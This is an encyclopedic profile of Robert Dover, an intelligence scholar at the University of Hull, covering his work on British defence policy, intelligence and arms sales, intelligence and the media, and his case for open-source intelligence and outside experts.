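# Robert Dover: intelligence scholar at the University of Hull

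## Dover's career and the study of intelligence

Robert Dover, who also publishes as Rob Dover, is a scholar of intelligence at the University of Hull in England. He writes about how governments use intelligence and about tradecraft, the working methods of intelligence officers and analysts. His university profile, *Professor Rob Dover*, lists him as Professor of Intelligence and National Security and Dean. As dean, he leads Hull University Business School. He first studied European defence policy and came to intelligence through research on the arms trade.

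### What the field covers

Intelligence studies is the academic study of intelligence agencies and their methods, history and place in government. Its scholars work largely from released files, interviews, official inquiries and occasional leaks, because agencies keep their current work secret. To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a government wants to know whether a neighbouring country is about to buy submarines.

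Much of the answer may be openly available. The neighbour publishes a defence budget, its navy advertises for engineers, and a satellite company sells photographs of a dock that builders are widening. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available material like this. The photographs count even though they cost money, because anyone can buy them.

The neighbour will try to hide the rest, so the government may turn to secret collection, which means gathering information covertly through people or technology. Its signals agency might intercept messages between the navy and a shipyard. Its foreign intelligence service might recruit an official in the defence ministry, who reports which yard the minister prefers. The official's reports are human intelligence (HUMINT), which comes from people such as agents and informants. The messages are also secret,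 but they are not HUMINT because no informant supplied them. Intercepted messages might also come from an ally, since Britain shares intelligence with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States in the Five Eyes alliance.

Ministers cannot yet tell from these reports what to expect. The budget has money for one submarine and the official speaks of four, but the official may be boasting or passing on gossip. Analysts compare the reports, ask how each source could know, and conclude that an order for two within the year is likely. This conclusion is an intelligence assessment, a judgement that analysts make for decision-makers from all the information available. The analysts may also ask a naval engineer at a university what the wider dock could hold. Academics and other specialists who advise intelligence bodies without working for them are called outside experts. Ministers then decide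 what, if anything, to do about the submarines.

A scholar who opens the file thirty years later asks instead whether the assessment was right, whether any minister read it, and whether the official in the ministry added anything that the budget and the photographs had not already shown. Dover's later work on open sources centres on that last question, but his first research was not closely related to it.

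### British defence and the European Union

Dover took a BA and an MA at the University of Nottingham and a PhD at the University of Bristol, according to a second University of Hull profile, *Professor Robert Dover*. His doctoral thesis, *The Europeanisation of British defence policy 1997-2000* (2004), supervised by Anthony Forster, critically evaluated liberal intergovernmentalism, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's theory of European integration. The theory explains integration in three steps. First, domestic interest groups, above all producers, press their wishes on a government, which combines them into a national position. Governments then bargain with one another, and the strongest get most of what they want. Finally, they hand some sovereignty to common institutions to make their promises to each other credible.

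Dover held posts at Bristol and then at King's College London, where he directed the taught master's programme in defence studies. While he was at King's, he published *Europeanization of British Defence Policy* (Dover, 2007), which grew out of his doctoral research and extended it to 2005. The book departed from most of the existing literature on "Europeanization", which looked at how membership of the European Union changes what national governments do, with pressure running from Brussels to the capitals. Dover argued that in defence the British government had "uploaded" its own preferences to the European level and so tied its partners to them.

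The central case is the Anglo-French summit at Saint-Malo in December 1998, from which the European Security and Defence Policy developed. The initiative needs explaining because it contradicted both the Labour Party's published policy before and just after the 1997 election and the Amsterdam treaty that Tony Blair had signed. In Dover's account, a small group of Ministry of Defence officials started it, Blair put his political weight behind it, and only then did officials sound out interest groups for support. The government therefore made the policy before seeking a constituency for it, which reversed Moravcsik's first step.

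The other two steps held up better. Britain, France and Germany dominated the bargaining at the Nice summit of December 2000, where governments settled the terms. Dover found that the result matched British aims very closely, and that Britain did not have to make concessions in other policy areas to get it. He argued that Britain gave up a little sovereignty to gain a way of co-ordinating European forces. British officials wanted partners who could intervene in crises like those in the Balkans, and who would reshape their armed forces as Britain had begun to do after its 1998 defence review.

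It is less clear whether all this amounted to a change of heart about NATO. Some analysts and political opponents thought that Saint-Malo threatened the alliance. Dover thought it changed the method but kept the old preference for NATO. In his reading, European forces could act with the United States, or without it when it preferred to stay out, and this would strengthen the alliance. He granted that the same events could also support the view that the preference itself had shifted, but he thought the weight of the evidence was against it.

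The quarrel over the 2003 invasion of Iraq soured relations so badly that, by Dover's account, France refused further co-operation with Britain on deepening defence integration and became obstinate over the EU budget and farm policy. Britain may have held its partners to what they had already signed, but it could not make them go further. Governments were also losing control of the arms trade. The European Commission was pushing to integrate the trade and manufacturers were going international, while the British government continued to treat its European partners as competitors. In this case the manufacturers' wishes became government policy more or less directly, as Moravcsik's theory predicts.

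Dover based the book on more than fifty interviews with officials and politicians who had taken part in the events, and checked them against government documents and other reports. He acknowledged that bias, in both the researcher and the person interviewed, makes the truth hard to establish. People who helped make a policy tend to remember their own part as decisive, which is a reason for some caution about an account that credits a few officials with starting everything. This problem is worse for historians of intelligence, because they often have fewer documents to check memories against.

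### Spies and arms sales

The book briefly mentions that the British government used covert measures against competitors to win business for British companies. Dover devoted an article to that subject, *For Queen and Company* (2007), in the journal *Political Studies*. It covers the legal arms trade and the part that the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), the Defence Intelligence Staff and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, played in it.

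Dover found that intelligence had supported private British businesses and had occasionally covered rival manufacturers' negotiating positions. In the submarine example, the messages would be intercepted in the same way, but they would now go to a British shipyard hoping to win the order, and would perhaps show what a foreign competitor meant to charge. Dover's first concern was that many public assets were serving private interests, and that the interests of the British government and those of one section of industry had become hard to tell apart.

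Dover had also set out the opposing case in the book. Governments and industry lobbyists argue that a country which makes its own weapons keeps its freedom of action, and that the contracts are too large for anything else in the national economy to replace. Defence jobs also matter to members of parliament whose constituencies have them. If all that is right, helping a manufacturer serves the public. But the argument depends on the size of the net benefit to the economy, which, as Dover noted, is much disputed.

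His second finding, which may be the more useful one for intelligence studies, concerns the machinery of government. The support for arms sales ran through practices parallel to the Joint Intelligence Committee that were much less centralised and often informal. Standard descriptions of British intelligence put the committee at the centre, as the body through which the government sets the agencies' tasks and receives their analysis, so Dover concluded that the accepted picture of the system needed some reassessment. Researchers who worked only from the committee's papers could miss such dealings altogether.

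*For Queen and Company* very probably won Dover the Wilfrid Harrison Prize, which the UK's Political Studies Association gives each year for the best paper in *Political Studies*. The University of Hull's record of the prize gives the date as 2007 but doesn't name the paper. The identification rests on the journal and year, since the index IDEAS lists the article in *Political Studies* for December 2007. A December issue would have left the judges little time before the new year, so the prize's date presumably refers to the year's volume rather than the day of the award. According to Hull's profiles, which again give no title, the association later shortlisted Dover for its best article of the decade.

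### Loughborough, Leicester and the specialist group

Dover spent the next nine years, until 2016, at Loughborough University as Senior Lecturer in International Relations, according to E-IR's *Author profile*. He stayed active in the study of European politics for a time, serving from 2007 to 2015 as secretary of a standing group on the European Union at the European Consortium for Political Research and later running its communications. But his own research was moving towards intelligence and its place in public life. He edited *Spinning Intelligence*, on intelligence agencies and the media, with Michael Goodman, and in June 2012 he presented a paper called *The Place of Intelligence in Political Narratives* at a conference in Edinburgh.

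During these years, Dover was associate dean for enterprise and directed the Glendonbrook Institute for Enterprise Development at Loughborough's London campus, where he managed the university's dealings with business partners. That experience helps explain why a specialist in espionage now heads a business school.

From 2011 to 2020 he also convened the Security and Intelligence Studies Group, which belongs to the Political Studies Association and which Dover describes as a joint group with the British International Studies Association. Its stated purpose, quoted in Powerbase's *Security and Intelligence Studies Group*, is to promote "policy-orientated studies of intelligence and security services" while drawing on comparative and historical work. The group dates from 1993, and the Centre for Intelligence and International Security Studies at Aberystwyth credits Ken Robertson of the University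 of Reading with inspiring it. Robertson had also inspired an older Study Group on Intelligence in 1982.

The wiki also reports that an American body, the Consortium for the Study of Intelligence, has said it acted as a catalyst for the group's creation, which is a weaker claim than having founded it. Powerbase describes the consortium's parent organisation as a neoconservative think tank with intelligence links. The claim touches on a long-standing difficulty in the field, that scholars often need the goodwill of the people they study. As convenor for nine years, Dover was among the British academics who had to manage that relationship. The title of a short piece he wrote in 2012 for the international studies association's magazine, *Making an impact on security and intelligence*, suggests that he wanted the research to be useful to practitioners.

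In 2016 Dover moved to the University of Leicester as Associate Professor of Intelligence and International Security, a title that included intelligence, unlike his title at Loughborough. While there he reviewed Christopher Andrew's long history of intelligence, *The Secret World*, and Mark Urban's account of the Skripal case for a research centre at Pembroke College, Oxford. In *A World Shaped by Spying*, Dover (2018) acknowledged that calling intelligence misunderstood, or the "hidden wiring", is a cliché, but thought these clichés held a good deal of truth. He had used the same image, and shown a similar curiosity, in the preface to his defence book, where he wrote of trying to unravel the wiring of domestic policy.

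### Hull

Dover joined Hull in February 2021, but accounts of his chair there differ. On The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, his own biography says he joined as Professor of Intelligence and National Security, while the list of posts below it gives Professor of Criminology. An earlier University of Hull biography largely reconciles the two, describing him as "Professor of Criminology, specialising in intelligence and national security". He also headed the School of Criminology, Sociology and Policing, and the teaching subjects he lists suit that setting: cybersecurity, cyber-enabled crime and "Hacking for Law Enforcement".

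Since the move, Dover has written a book on intelligence agencies in the digital age, *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy* (2022), and has worked with M. Farooqi on jihadi terrorism, using organisational theory where most accounts start from religion. Also in 2022, he, Huw Dylan and Goodman edited *A Research Agenda for Intelligence Studies and Government*, which presents the field as increasingly international and diverse at a time when more governments are releasing their records. He also led a small publicly funded project, begun in September 2023, on how people sign up for digital identities.

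In April 2024 Hull made him interim executive dean of its Faculty of Business, Law and Politics, which he helped to redesign as part of a wider university reorganisation. He became full dean in August 2025. His professorship is now named after his specialism, and he has since worked on a handbook on human intelligence, one of the research interests listed on his Hull profile.

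## Books with Michael Goodman on intelligence, the media and public trust

Most people learn about intelligence agencies from the news and television drama, and the agencies have long tried to influence both. *Spinning Intelligence* (Dover and Goodman, 2009) collects a dozen essays on the subject by academics, journalists and former officials. Its subtitle, *Why Intelligence Needs the Media, Why the Media Needs Intelligence*, gives its thesis. Michael Goodman, a historian of intelligence at King's College London, has edited five books with Dover, including this one.

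In their introduction to *Spinning Intelligence*, the editors called the relationship between intelligence and the media "fluid", "contradictory" and "occasionally supportive". Mark Mansfield (2010), who had spent two decades in public affairs jobs at the CIA, reviewed the book for a CIA journal and thought that the essays supported this description.

### What each side gains and risks

A reporter with a contact in an intelligence agency can get exclusive stories, which helps the reporter's career. The agency can give the public its version of events without publishing anything itself. Its analysts also use the news as open-source intelligence, as the intelligence scholar Peter Gill noted in an endorsement for Dover and Goodman's publisher. Gill also counted the enemy of the day as a party to the relationship, since propaganda may be meant for foreign readers too.

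Two contributors explained why the relationship is still tense. In Mansfield's summary, Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, wrote that spies and journalists both try to uncover what is hidden, work to tight deadlines and protect their sources. But newspapers have to sell, so editors play to what Omand called a "magical reality", the public's imagined world of spying, which even a well-informed reporter finds hard to ignore. He proposed that agencies explain their purpose and ethics to the public before a crisis, and ask in return for more understanding of why they must keep sources and methods secret.

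Tony Campbell, a former head of Canadian intelligence analysis, attributed the tension between intelligence agencies and the media to how the institutions work. Both collect, analyse and pass on information, but an agency belongs to the state and works in secret for policymakers, while a newspaper is usually a private business that works openly for its readers. Campbell thought the tension had become more serious, partly because democratic governments were more tempted to politicise intelligence.

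The main risk for the agencies is exposure. Journalists uncovered the CIA's practice of secretly moving terrorist suspects between countries, known as "rendition", and British complicity in it. Reporters risk depending on people whose claims they cannot check, as Paul Lashmar, an investigative journalist who became an academic, knew from experience. *Urinal or conduit?* (Lashmar, 2013) describes how MI6 began in the early 1990s to talk to one reporter at each of a few large news organisations. David Rose of *The Observer* learned the terms over lunch in May 1992. He could not attribute anything to MI6 or admit that the conversations had happened, and he would lose all access if he did either. MI5 later offered Lashmar much the same terms at the *Independent* newspapers, where he usually had to credit "a Whitehall source".

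Readers cannot tell from such a phrase that an agency is making its own case. In the late 1990s *The Sunday Telegraph* accused a son of the Libyan leader, Colonel Gaddafi, of counterfeiting and money laundering, and attributed the allegations to a British banking official. Lashmar recounts that MI6 officials had supplied the story, and that their role emerged only in the libel case that followed. The newspaper could not support the allegations and paid damages.

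When the agencies extended the arrangement to more reporters, they promised not to plant stories with them. But a source can also mislead by answering questions. Four weeks after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the agencies were still wrongly telling reporters through these channels that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

In their afterword, Dover and Goodman asked how different spies and journalists are. They concluded that both seek knowledge and try to inform the people they serve, but that the spy carries the heavier burden, because a journalist who gets something wrong can apologise or print a correction. Iraq does not fit this distinction well, because newspapers repeated the agencies' error and so shared responsibility for a false case for war that no later correction could undo.

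### A false story about the hydrogen bomb

Chapman Pincher, who reported on defence and espionage for the *Daily Express*, wrote his chapter in his nineties. He was proud of once being compared to a public urinal where ministers and officials queued up to leak. Pincher said the remark was made in Parliament, though Lashmar credits it to the historian E. P. Thompson. Pincher also described one occasion when he knowingly published a falsehood for the government.

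In 1957 Britain was preparing to test its first hydrogen bombs off Malden Island in the Pacific. By Pincher's account, which Mansfield retells, Japanese protesters who feared radioactive fallout were planning to sail a thousand small ships into the area. Officials told Pincher that Britain's entire defence policy would be ruined if the protest stopped the tests, which were scheduled for May. He agreed to help, and reported on the front page that technical problems with the bomb had delayed the tests by a month. Other news organisations picked up the story. The tests went ahead in May, and no protest fleet appeared.

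The trick kept the sea clear of protesters and gave the *Express* a front-page story. But it depended on the newspaper's reputation for telling the truth, and it deceived British readers along with the Japanese. The story gave those readers a false date and a false account of the state of the weapon, and they had no way of knowing that their government was trying to avoid a protest.

The story may not have been what kept the ships away. Pincher's evidence for the danger seems to have come largely from the officials who wanted his help, and a thousand small vessels would have had to cross several thousand miles of ocean. Goodman's own chapter described how the BBC also co-operated with British intelligence, in a long and mutually beneficial relationship that he called "a happy marriage".

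### Television drama

Dover's chapter, *From Vauxhall Cross with Love*, turned from news to entertainment. He argued that television series such as the American *24* and the British *Spooks* "condition the public" in how to think about intelligence, counterterrorism and state violence. In his view, they repeatedly suggested that terrorists could cripple Britain or the United States at any moment. He was therefore not surprised that large majorities in Western opinion polls believed terrorists wanted to end their way of life.

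The polls are weak evidence for this. People who had watched the news after the attacks of September 2001 could have reached the same belief without seeing either programme. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to compare the programmes' viewers with similar people who had not watched them. In a description carried by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the publisher makes an even stronger claim, that popular culture "helped create rendition and facilitate torture". Dover's more modest point, that these dramas are not a neutral portrait of intelligence work, is much easier to accept.

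### What reviewers disputed

Mansfield thought Omand's essay the most insightful in the book and Richard Aldrich's the least compelling. Aldrich, a professor at the University of Warwick, had written that American agencies had arguably always been remarkably close to the press, and that elements within them had long courted it. Mansfield replied that the CIA had no formal public affairs office until the late 1970s and that press coverage of the agency had been unflattering for 35 years. The lack of a public affairs office proves little, since British agencies cultivated journalists for decades without press offices. Mansfield's objection about James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, was stronger. Aldrich described Risen as indicted in 2008, but he had received a subpoena to testify about his confidential sources.

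Manning (2010) repeated the mistake about Risen in a warm review, *A challenge to the spook agencies' media spin*. Selwyn Manning, a journalist, took the book as evidence that reporters become subservient to whoever controls classified information. He singled out Steve Hewitt and Scott Lucas's chapter on American agencies' manipulation of the press, and called on journalists to correct the imbalance. Mansfield had been more struck by the examples of co-operation, and the essays support both readings. Neither reviewer disputed that the subject deserved a book, and Lashmar later credited the volume with partly making up for years of neglect.

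### Snowden and the press as a regulator

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large cache of secret documents about electronic surveillance. *The NSA, Snowden and the Media* (Dover, 2014) returned to the book's thesis and argued that there would have been no scandal without the established newspapers. WikiLeaks had published redacted American diplomatic cables for anyone to read, while almost all of Snowden's material reached the public in journalists' summaries. Dover found it ironic that the summaries arguably had more political effect. He thought this was partly because the cables concerned remote diplomats, while the surveillance affected readers' own messages. The story also grew as newspapers, broadcasters, foreign governments and social media responded to one another.

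Publishing in several countries at once also protected the story. Dover thought the government could have stopped publication fairly easily with an injunction if Snowden had gone only to *The Guardian* in London.

Sir Malcolm Rifkind, who chaired Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, objected that Alan Rusbridger, editor of *The Guardian*, did not know enough about the material or its context to judge what was safe to release. Dover answered that the public plainly cared about the surveillance and that the official overseers had not raised it. He offered three explanations, which might all be partly true: the overseers did not know about it, they did not think it worth their attention, or the oversight system was not fit for purpose.

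This is a good argument for publishing something, but it does not fully answer Rifkind's objection. An editor does not learn which details would endanger a source just because a committee has failed. Readers who see only summaries also have to trust the newspaper's selection, much as they would otherwise have to trust the agency.

Dover wanted Parliament and the courts, rather than newspapers, to oversee the agencies in the long term, with the press as a check on exceptional abuses. He called the press's role "regulation by revelation", a phrase Aldrich had used as the title of his chapter in *Spinning Intelligence*. *The Role of News Media in Intelligence Oversight* breaks that role down further. The press can pass information to official overseers and prompt them to act, stand in for them as a watchdog, or lend legitimacy, but it can also become a lapdog.

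The phrase appears again in the title of a paper, *Regulation by Revelation*, in which Dover (2017) argued that domestic security agencies had unparalleled access to private lives but were overwhelmed by the volume of material and had become only marginally more effective. If that is right, the public had given up a good deal of privacy for a small gain in security.

### Later volumes, the "deep state" and Covid-19

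The later collections deal with intelligence more broadly. *Learning from the Secret Past* (2011) draws lessons for present-day officials from cases in British intelligence history since the Second World War, an aim it shares with the editors' Lessons Learned project. Dover and Goodman edited the *Routledge Companion to Intelligence Studies* (2013), a general survey of the field, with Claudia Hillebrand. The *Palgrave Handbook of Security, Risk and Intelligence* (2017), which they edited with Huw Dylan, is about how governments and their agencies should adapt to new threats. The same three editors considered future scholarship in *A Research Agenda for Intelligence Studies and Government* (2022).

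Dover wrote the chapter on the "deep state" in the 2022 volume. He noted that the term has described the complex of armed forces, intelligence agencies and industry in countries such as the United States, Britain, India, Egypt and Turkey. More recently, populists and conspiracy theorists have appropriated it.

Scholars can investigate the older meaning. In his work on arms sales, Dover had found that British agencies helped private manufacturers through informal channels, which is close to what the term first meant. The conspiracy theorists' version is much harder to test because a believer can always treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up. Official secrecy makes this worse because the public often cannot see the records that would settle the matter.

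In a chapter on populism and Covid-19, also from 2022 in its Routledge edition, Dover argued that "anti-system" politicians in power, together with compliant traditional and digital media, had created a climate of disinformation and uncertainty for ordinary people during the pandemic. This is a harsher view of the press than he took over Snowden, but the two are compatible. He had praised newspapers for challenging the government in 2013, and he complained that too many of them had gone along with the people in power during the pandemic.

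### The Moscow warning

Dover also writes about trust between governments, often in short articles for the general public. On 22 March 2024, gunmen attacked the Crocus City concert hall near Moscow and killed 137 people, according to the count a few days later. Early that month, the United States had warned its citizens to avoid large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, for 48 hours, and American officials said they had passed the information to Russia. *Moscow attacks* (Dover, 2024) considered why the Kremlin might have disregarded the warning.

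Dover thought a CIA warning highly credible in itself, given the agency's access to communications and human intelligence. But the Russian government felt that it was at war with the West and knew that the CIA was giving Ukraine military intelligence, so Russian leaders would find it hard to take the warning seriously, or even to admit that they had received it. Afterwards they had a political reason to play down the role of Isis-K, a regional branch of Islamic State, because blaming Ukraine helped to justify the war. He suggested that the CIA, for its part, might have wanted to begin repairing relations with Russia and to prevent Ukraine from being blamed.

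This explains why Russia might have ignored the warning, but it does not show that Russia did, and Dover wrote only that it "may have". Russia may simply have relaxed its guard before the gunmen came because the 48 hours covered by the warning had passed quietly. Even a security service that trusted the CIA completely might have done the same.

Four years earlier, in *Trust in Interstate Intelligence Sharing*, Dover (2020) had warned of the opposite danger, that of assuming that more sharing leads to better results. His main example was "Curveball", an informant of German intelligence who claimed to know about Iraqi weapons programmes and wanted Saddam Hussein's regime to end. The allies trusted their German partners to have checked him, and his unreliable claims became a central part of the case for war. Sharing can also hurt the country that supplies the intelligence, as Britain found when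 counterterrorism material it had given the United States became public after the 2017 Manchester bombing.

The allies believed Curveball too readily, and the Kremlin may have dismissed the CIA too quickly. In both cases, political wishes got in the way of judging the information. In the Moscow article, Dover said the rule was to focus on "what is there, not what you would like to be there".

That is hard to do with a report from an adversary, which will rarely reveal how it got the information. Even allies have reasons for suspicion. Dover pointed out that the United States had used compromised cipher machines to read NATO allies' messages during the Cold War, and that the Five Eyes countries presumably still spy on friendly states. In his account, they can keep sharing intelligence because they rely on agreed security classifications and rules about who may pass what to whom. Russia and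 the West had also exchanged intelligence on terrorist groups, at least until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By March 2024 the Kremlin had much less recent experience of such exchanges to offset its suspicion of the CIA.

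## The case for open sources and outside experts

Dover's research from 2016 to 2020 also started from Iraq, and examined how analysts reach an intelligence assessment and whom they consult. He argued that assessments are more likely to fail when they draw on too few kinds of source, and that British analysts made too little use of open and academic material. He therefore wanted agencies to consult outside experts regularly. He developed most of this argument with Goodman, but took it furthest in his solo work.

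### Too few kinds of source

The first premise came from two official reviews. Lord Butler, who examined the intelligence on Iraqi weapons in 2004, wanted challenge to become "an accepted and routine part of the assessment process". He also wanted the Joint Intelligence Committee and its staff to have a wide range of information, especially where political and social questions mattered. The Blackett Review of 2011 dealt with unlikely but very damaging events, and six of its eleven recommendations concerned closer work with academics. In *Impactful scholarship in intelligence*, an article in *British Politics*, Dover and Goodman (2018) thought these recommendations applied well beyond such events.

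Analysts who read the same secret reports and work in the same offices can all make the same mistake. They may assume that a foreign leader reasons as they would (mirror-imaging) or agree with one another too easily (groupthink). An academic who has done fieldwork in the country starts from different evidence. In the submarine example, a scholar of the neighbour's politics might know that its ministers like to announce large naval orders before elections and quietly cut them afterwards. That would help the analysts judge the official's claim about four submarines.

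But outside experts can help only if someone listens to them. In *Adding value to the intelligence community*, Dover (2020) named several specialists on Iraq and its region who published widely and gave evidence to parliamentarians. One of them, Rosemary Hollis, was able to brief officials directly. If the government could hear from such people and still get Iraq wrong, access to experts is not enough, and analysts also need some obligation to respond to what the experts tell them.

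### Why analysts leave open material unused

Dover and Goodman had been trying to supply this kind of challenge since 2008. Their Lessons Learned project matched government analysts with academics who wrote papers and gave seminars on subjects the analysts were working on. Some papers used cases from a few months to sixty years old to show good and bad analysis. One modest grant from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, provided £56,905 for the three years to May 2017.

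In the summer of 2016, Dover and Goodman interviewed seventeen Whitehall officials who had taken part in their project. Fourteen argued for closer links with universities, and nobody wanted weaker ones. The sample was not neutral, since the officials had all worked with the project and the interviewers ran it. Dover and Goodman acknowledged this but said the officials had not held back their criticism. Nearly all of them complained that academics lacked practical focus, and those complaints are probably more informative than the endorsements.

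Some of the barriers were mundane. Officials had trouble getting electronic journals because of cost and the way their offices were set up, and newcomers who did get access were often overwhelmed by the size of the databases. With no standard way to find an expert, officials rang people they already knew or looked through conference programmes. Approval to share protected material took a long time. Universities added to the problem because they reward an article in a prestigious journal above anything an academic writes for government. Dover and Goodman thought universities and research funders needed to change more than individual scholars did.

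Janjeva, Harris and Byrne (2022) support much of this in a separate study, *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security*. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 34 people from government, law enforcement, universities, companies and civil society. They found inadequate training, too little investment in digital tools, and a bias towards classified information, due partly to inertia and partly to the perceived power of the word "secret". Their evidence is stronger on this point than the seventeen interviews because they had no project of their own to defend.

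### Putting experts on a regular footing

Lessons Learned did not produce the regular system that Butler had wanted. Many officials told Dover and Goodman that it had achieved only "piecemeal success", because it had little money, worked mainly to the government's requests and had to operate under security controls. The officials wanted continuing advice but mostly received single papers. Contributors usually revised research they had already published, since the rules for assessing British universities gave no credit for work written to order.

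Closer arrangements are possible, but they cost more. *Robert Dover's "Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy"* (Dover, 2023), a short blog post, reproduces a page of his book that compares two of them. A department can hold a workshop and rely on its officials to keep secrets out of the conversation, but the choice of topic may still give something away. In his invented example, a department that invites experts on China's 5G networks reveals that it is worried about network security.

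The alternative is to bring the academic inside the agency. The agency then has to pay for security vetting, manage the newcomer, issue passes and perhaps a laptop, and make a business case for it all. The academic undergoes intrusive vetting and gives up some freedom to publish. After years inside, the academic may also come to share the assumptions that an outsider was supposed to question. *Politics, Policy, and the UK Impact Agenda* similarly warns that working with powerful institutions can jeopardise scholars' independence.

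By 2020 Dover thought the obstacle was the way intelligence was organised. Earlier reviews had expected outside experts to supplement secret collection and challenge analysts, but not to support decisions directly. In *Adding value to the intelligence community*, he proposed an Open-Source Intelligence Agency, comparable in size to the main intelligence agencies, to serve every government department. A health ministry facing a pandemic, for example, could ask it what other countries' hospitals were reporting.

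Americans had discussed a similar body for years. Scott (2024) pointed out in *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency* that the commission on the September 2001 attacks had recommended one. According to George Mason University's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025), the United States opened an Open Source Center in 2005 and moved it into the CIA's digital directorate ten years later. The debate was still going on when Usher (2024) argued for an agency in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency*. The CIA journal that published the article promised a rejoinder from a senior official.

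A separate agency would give open sources their own budget and staff, but it could also make them easier to ignore. If analysts prefer secret reports out of habit, they may treat a second agency's work as background reading. Janjeva and colleagues wanted OSINT integrated into existing analysis instead. Dover's version partly addresses the risk of being ignored, because many of its customers would be departments that have never relied much on secret reports.

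### What the agencies took up

Dover also worked directly with the agencies. The main account of the results is *A bridge for spies*, which the University of Leicester submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the periodic national assessment of university research. Letters from officials support its main claims.

| Date | Dover's part | Who vouched for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Helped to write the National Crime Agency's protocols for consulting outside experts | The agency's former head of capability |
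| 2017 | Designed and delivered, with a collaborator named Walsh, a training programme for 51 Five Eyes intelligence officers | The same former head of capability |
| June 2018 | Became NATO's first Commander's Academic Advisor | A NATO analysis division chief |
| October 2019 | Provided research that informed the new UK Intelligence Assessment Academy | The Cabinet Office's professional head of intelligence assessment |

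Leicester added that the Five Eyes group adopted the training standard in 2018 and that eight agencies had used it. Dover also helped the Cabinet Office recruit the academy's leaders and joined its advisory group. The National Crime Agency's director of intelligence wrote that easier rules for consulting people without security clearance had contributed to "an uptick" in outside sources.

The letters are good evidence that these things happened and that senior officials valued them. An agency's former head of capability should know who helped to write its protocols. But the letters cannot show what the agencies would have done without Dover, or that assessments became more accurate, which would require comparing forecasts with events before and after the change. Secrecy makes both questions harder to answer, and Dover and Goodman had noted that restrictions on operational information make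 such letters difficult to obtain. Some of the university and departmental managers who received the letters struggled to understand what they meant.

Leicester also had a financial reason to present the work favourably. According to *REF impact and the discipline of politics and international studies* (Moran and Browning, 2018), nearly £2 billion in annual research funding depends on the assessment. Cairney and Oliver complained that universities competing in it tell "an overly heroic story of individual academics".

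The crime agency's 2016 protocols came before all five publications that the University of Leicester listed as the underlying research, the earliest of which dates from 2017. Dover co-wrote four of them, and the fifth, his 2020 article, appeared after the academy had opened. King's College London was already running a programme for government analysts in 2008, and academics suggested an intelligence staff college to officials that same year, although Leicester called the academy the first systematic training for analysts. Dover seems to have contributed to reforms that several other people also wanted.

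### A smaller secret state

The earlier articles proposed using outside experts to improve a secret system. In *Hacker, Influencer, Faker, Spy*, Dover (2022) shifted the argument from analysts to the state and called for less of that system to be secret. The book was first due in the winter of 2020 and came out in October 2022. Hurst, its publisher, describes it as "a radical case for overhauling intelligence" around open sources, which would shrink the secret state while still supporting the work of modern governments.

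Part of Dover's reasoning concerns the people who work in intelligence. In a review for *Intelligence in Public Media*, a CIA officer using a pen name (Alexander 2023) quotes a passage in which Dover blames the process of intelligence and security-minded recruitment for "monocultures". An agency that vets everyone for the same qualities will tend to hire similar people, who are likely to miss similar things. If more of the work were open, the government could use people who would never pass the vetting, or never agree to it.

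Dover's other reason is that he regards intelligence as a small-p political force in Western democracies, because it shapes the assumptions through which people see society and the threats to it. He traces those assumptions in spy novels, films, television and video games, as he had done earlier with *24* and *Spooks*. If he is right, the size of the secret state matters even when its assessments are accurate.

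A government could accept everything Dover wrote about open sources and still sensibly keep its secret agencies at their present size. Janjeva and colleagues found that public information was becoming cheaper to collect while secret collection was becoming more expensive, which supports Dover's view. But they also found that good open-source work helps the agencies aim their secret capabilities better, which makes the secrets they obtain more valuable. The case for cutting the agencies depends more on Dover's political argument.

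Dover discusses AI at the end of the book, in what he called "a brief example of futurology" that also covers automation, quantum computing and the metaverse. He looked about five years ahead, to around 2027, because teachers of intelligence analysis generally tell students that a prediction will keep some validity for that long. But Hayden Peake, who also reviewed the book for the CIA's journal, mentioned lengthy comments on AI's potential. The case Dover had been making since 2016 did not depend on AI. In 2020 he wrote that trust was at the heart of all intelligence work, even though agencies were trying to lean "ever more heavily on computer aids".

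### Intentions that never appear in public

A government planning an attack will try to keep the plan secret. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* says that satellites and algorithms can count the trucks on a bridge, but it takes people to work out what the trucks are for. George Mason University supported a separate open-source agency but also held that OSINT could never replace high-value secret collection.

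The Russian invasion of Ukraine shows what open and secret sources can each contribute. Janjeva and colleagues recount that on 24 February 2022, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies followed traffic-jam alerts on Google Maps between the Russian city of Belgorod and the Ukrainian border. With a tip from a satellite company, they identified the Russian advance before it was widely known. But they could not have learned from traffic alerts what pretext Russia was preparing. Sir Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, said that "deeply secret intelligence" had covered planned false-flag operations and a Russian scheme to accuse Ukraine of using banned chemical weapons.

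Dover's proposals leave room for this. In 2018 he and Goodman wrote that academics could contribute mostly context, which analysts need to interpret reports from other regions and cultures. The agency he proposed in 2020 would work alongside the existing ones, and a smaller secret state would still gather some secret intelligence. The objection therefore bears on how far a government could safely cut, since one that gave up the wrong informant might not discover the mistake until too late. The book is less helpful on this question. Its conclusion, in a line Alexander quotes, is that there is "a better way for intelligence—but no obvious pathway to it".

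### When open collection becomes surveillance

Open-source work can be intrusive even though nobody has to intercept a message or recruit an informant. An agency that gathers public posts and buys commercial data about millions of people can put together facts that none of them meant to reveal, and a large open-source agency could watch more of the population than a small secret one.

British law gives some protection. According to Janjeva and colleagues, officials who could find something through a public search engine must legally do so before using more intrusive covert methods. This duty favours Dover's approach in any single enquiry but does less to limit the number of enquiries. The same study found that legal thresholds differed between departments and that internal policies did not always match the legislation, problems that a new agency would inherit.

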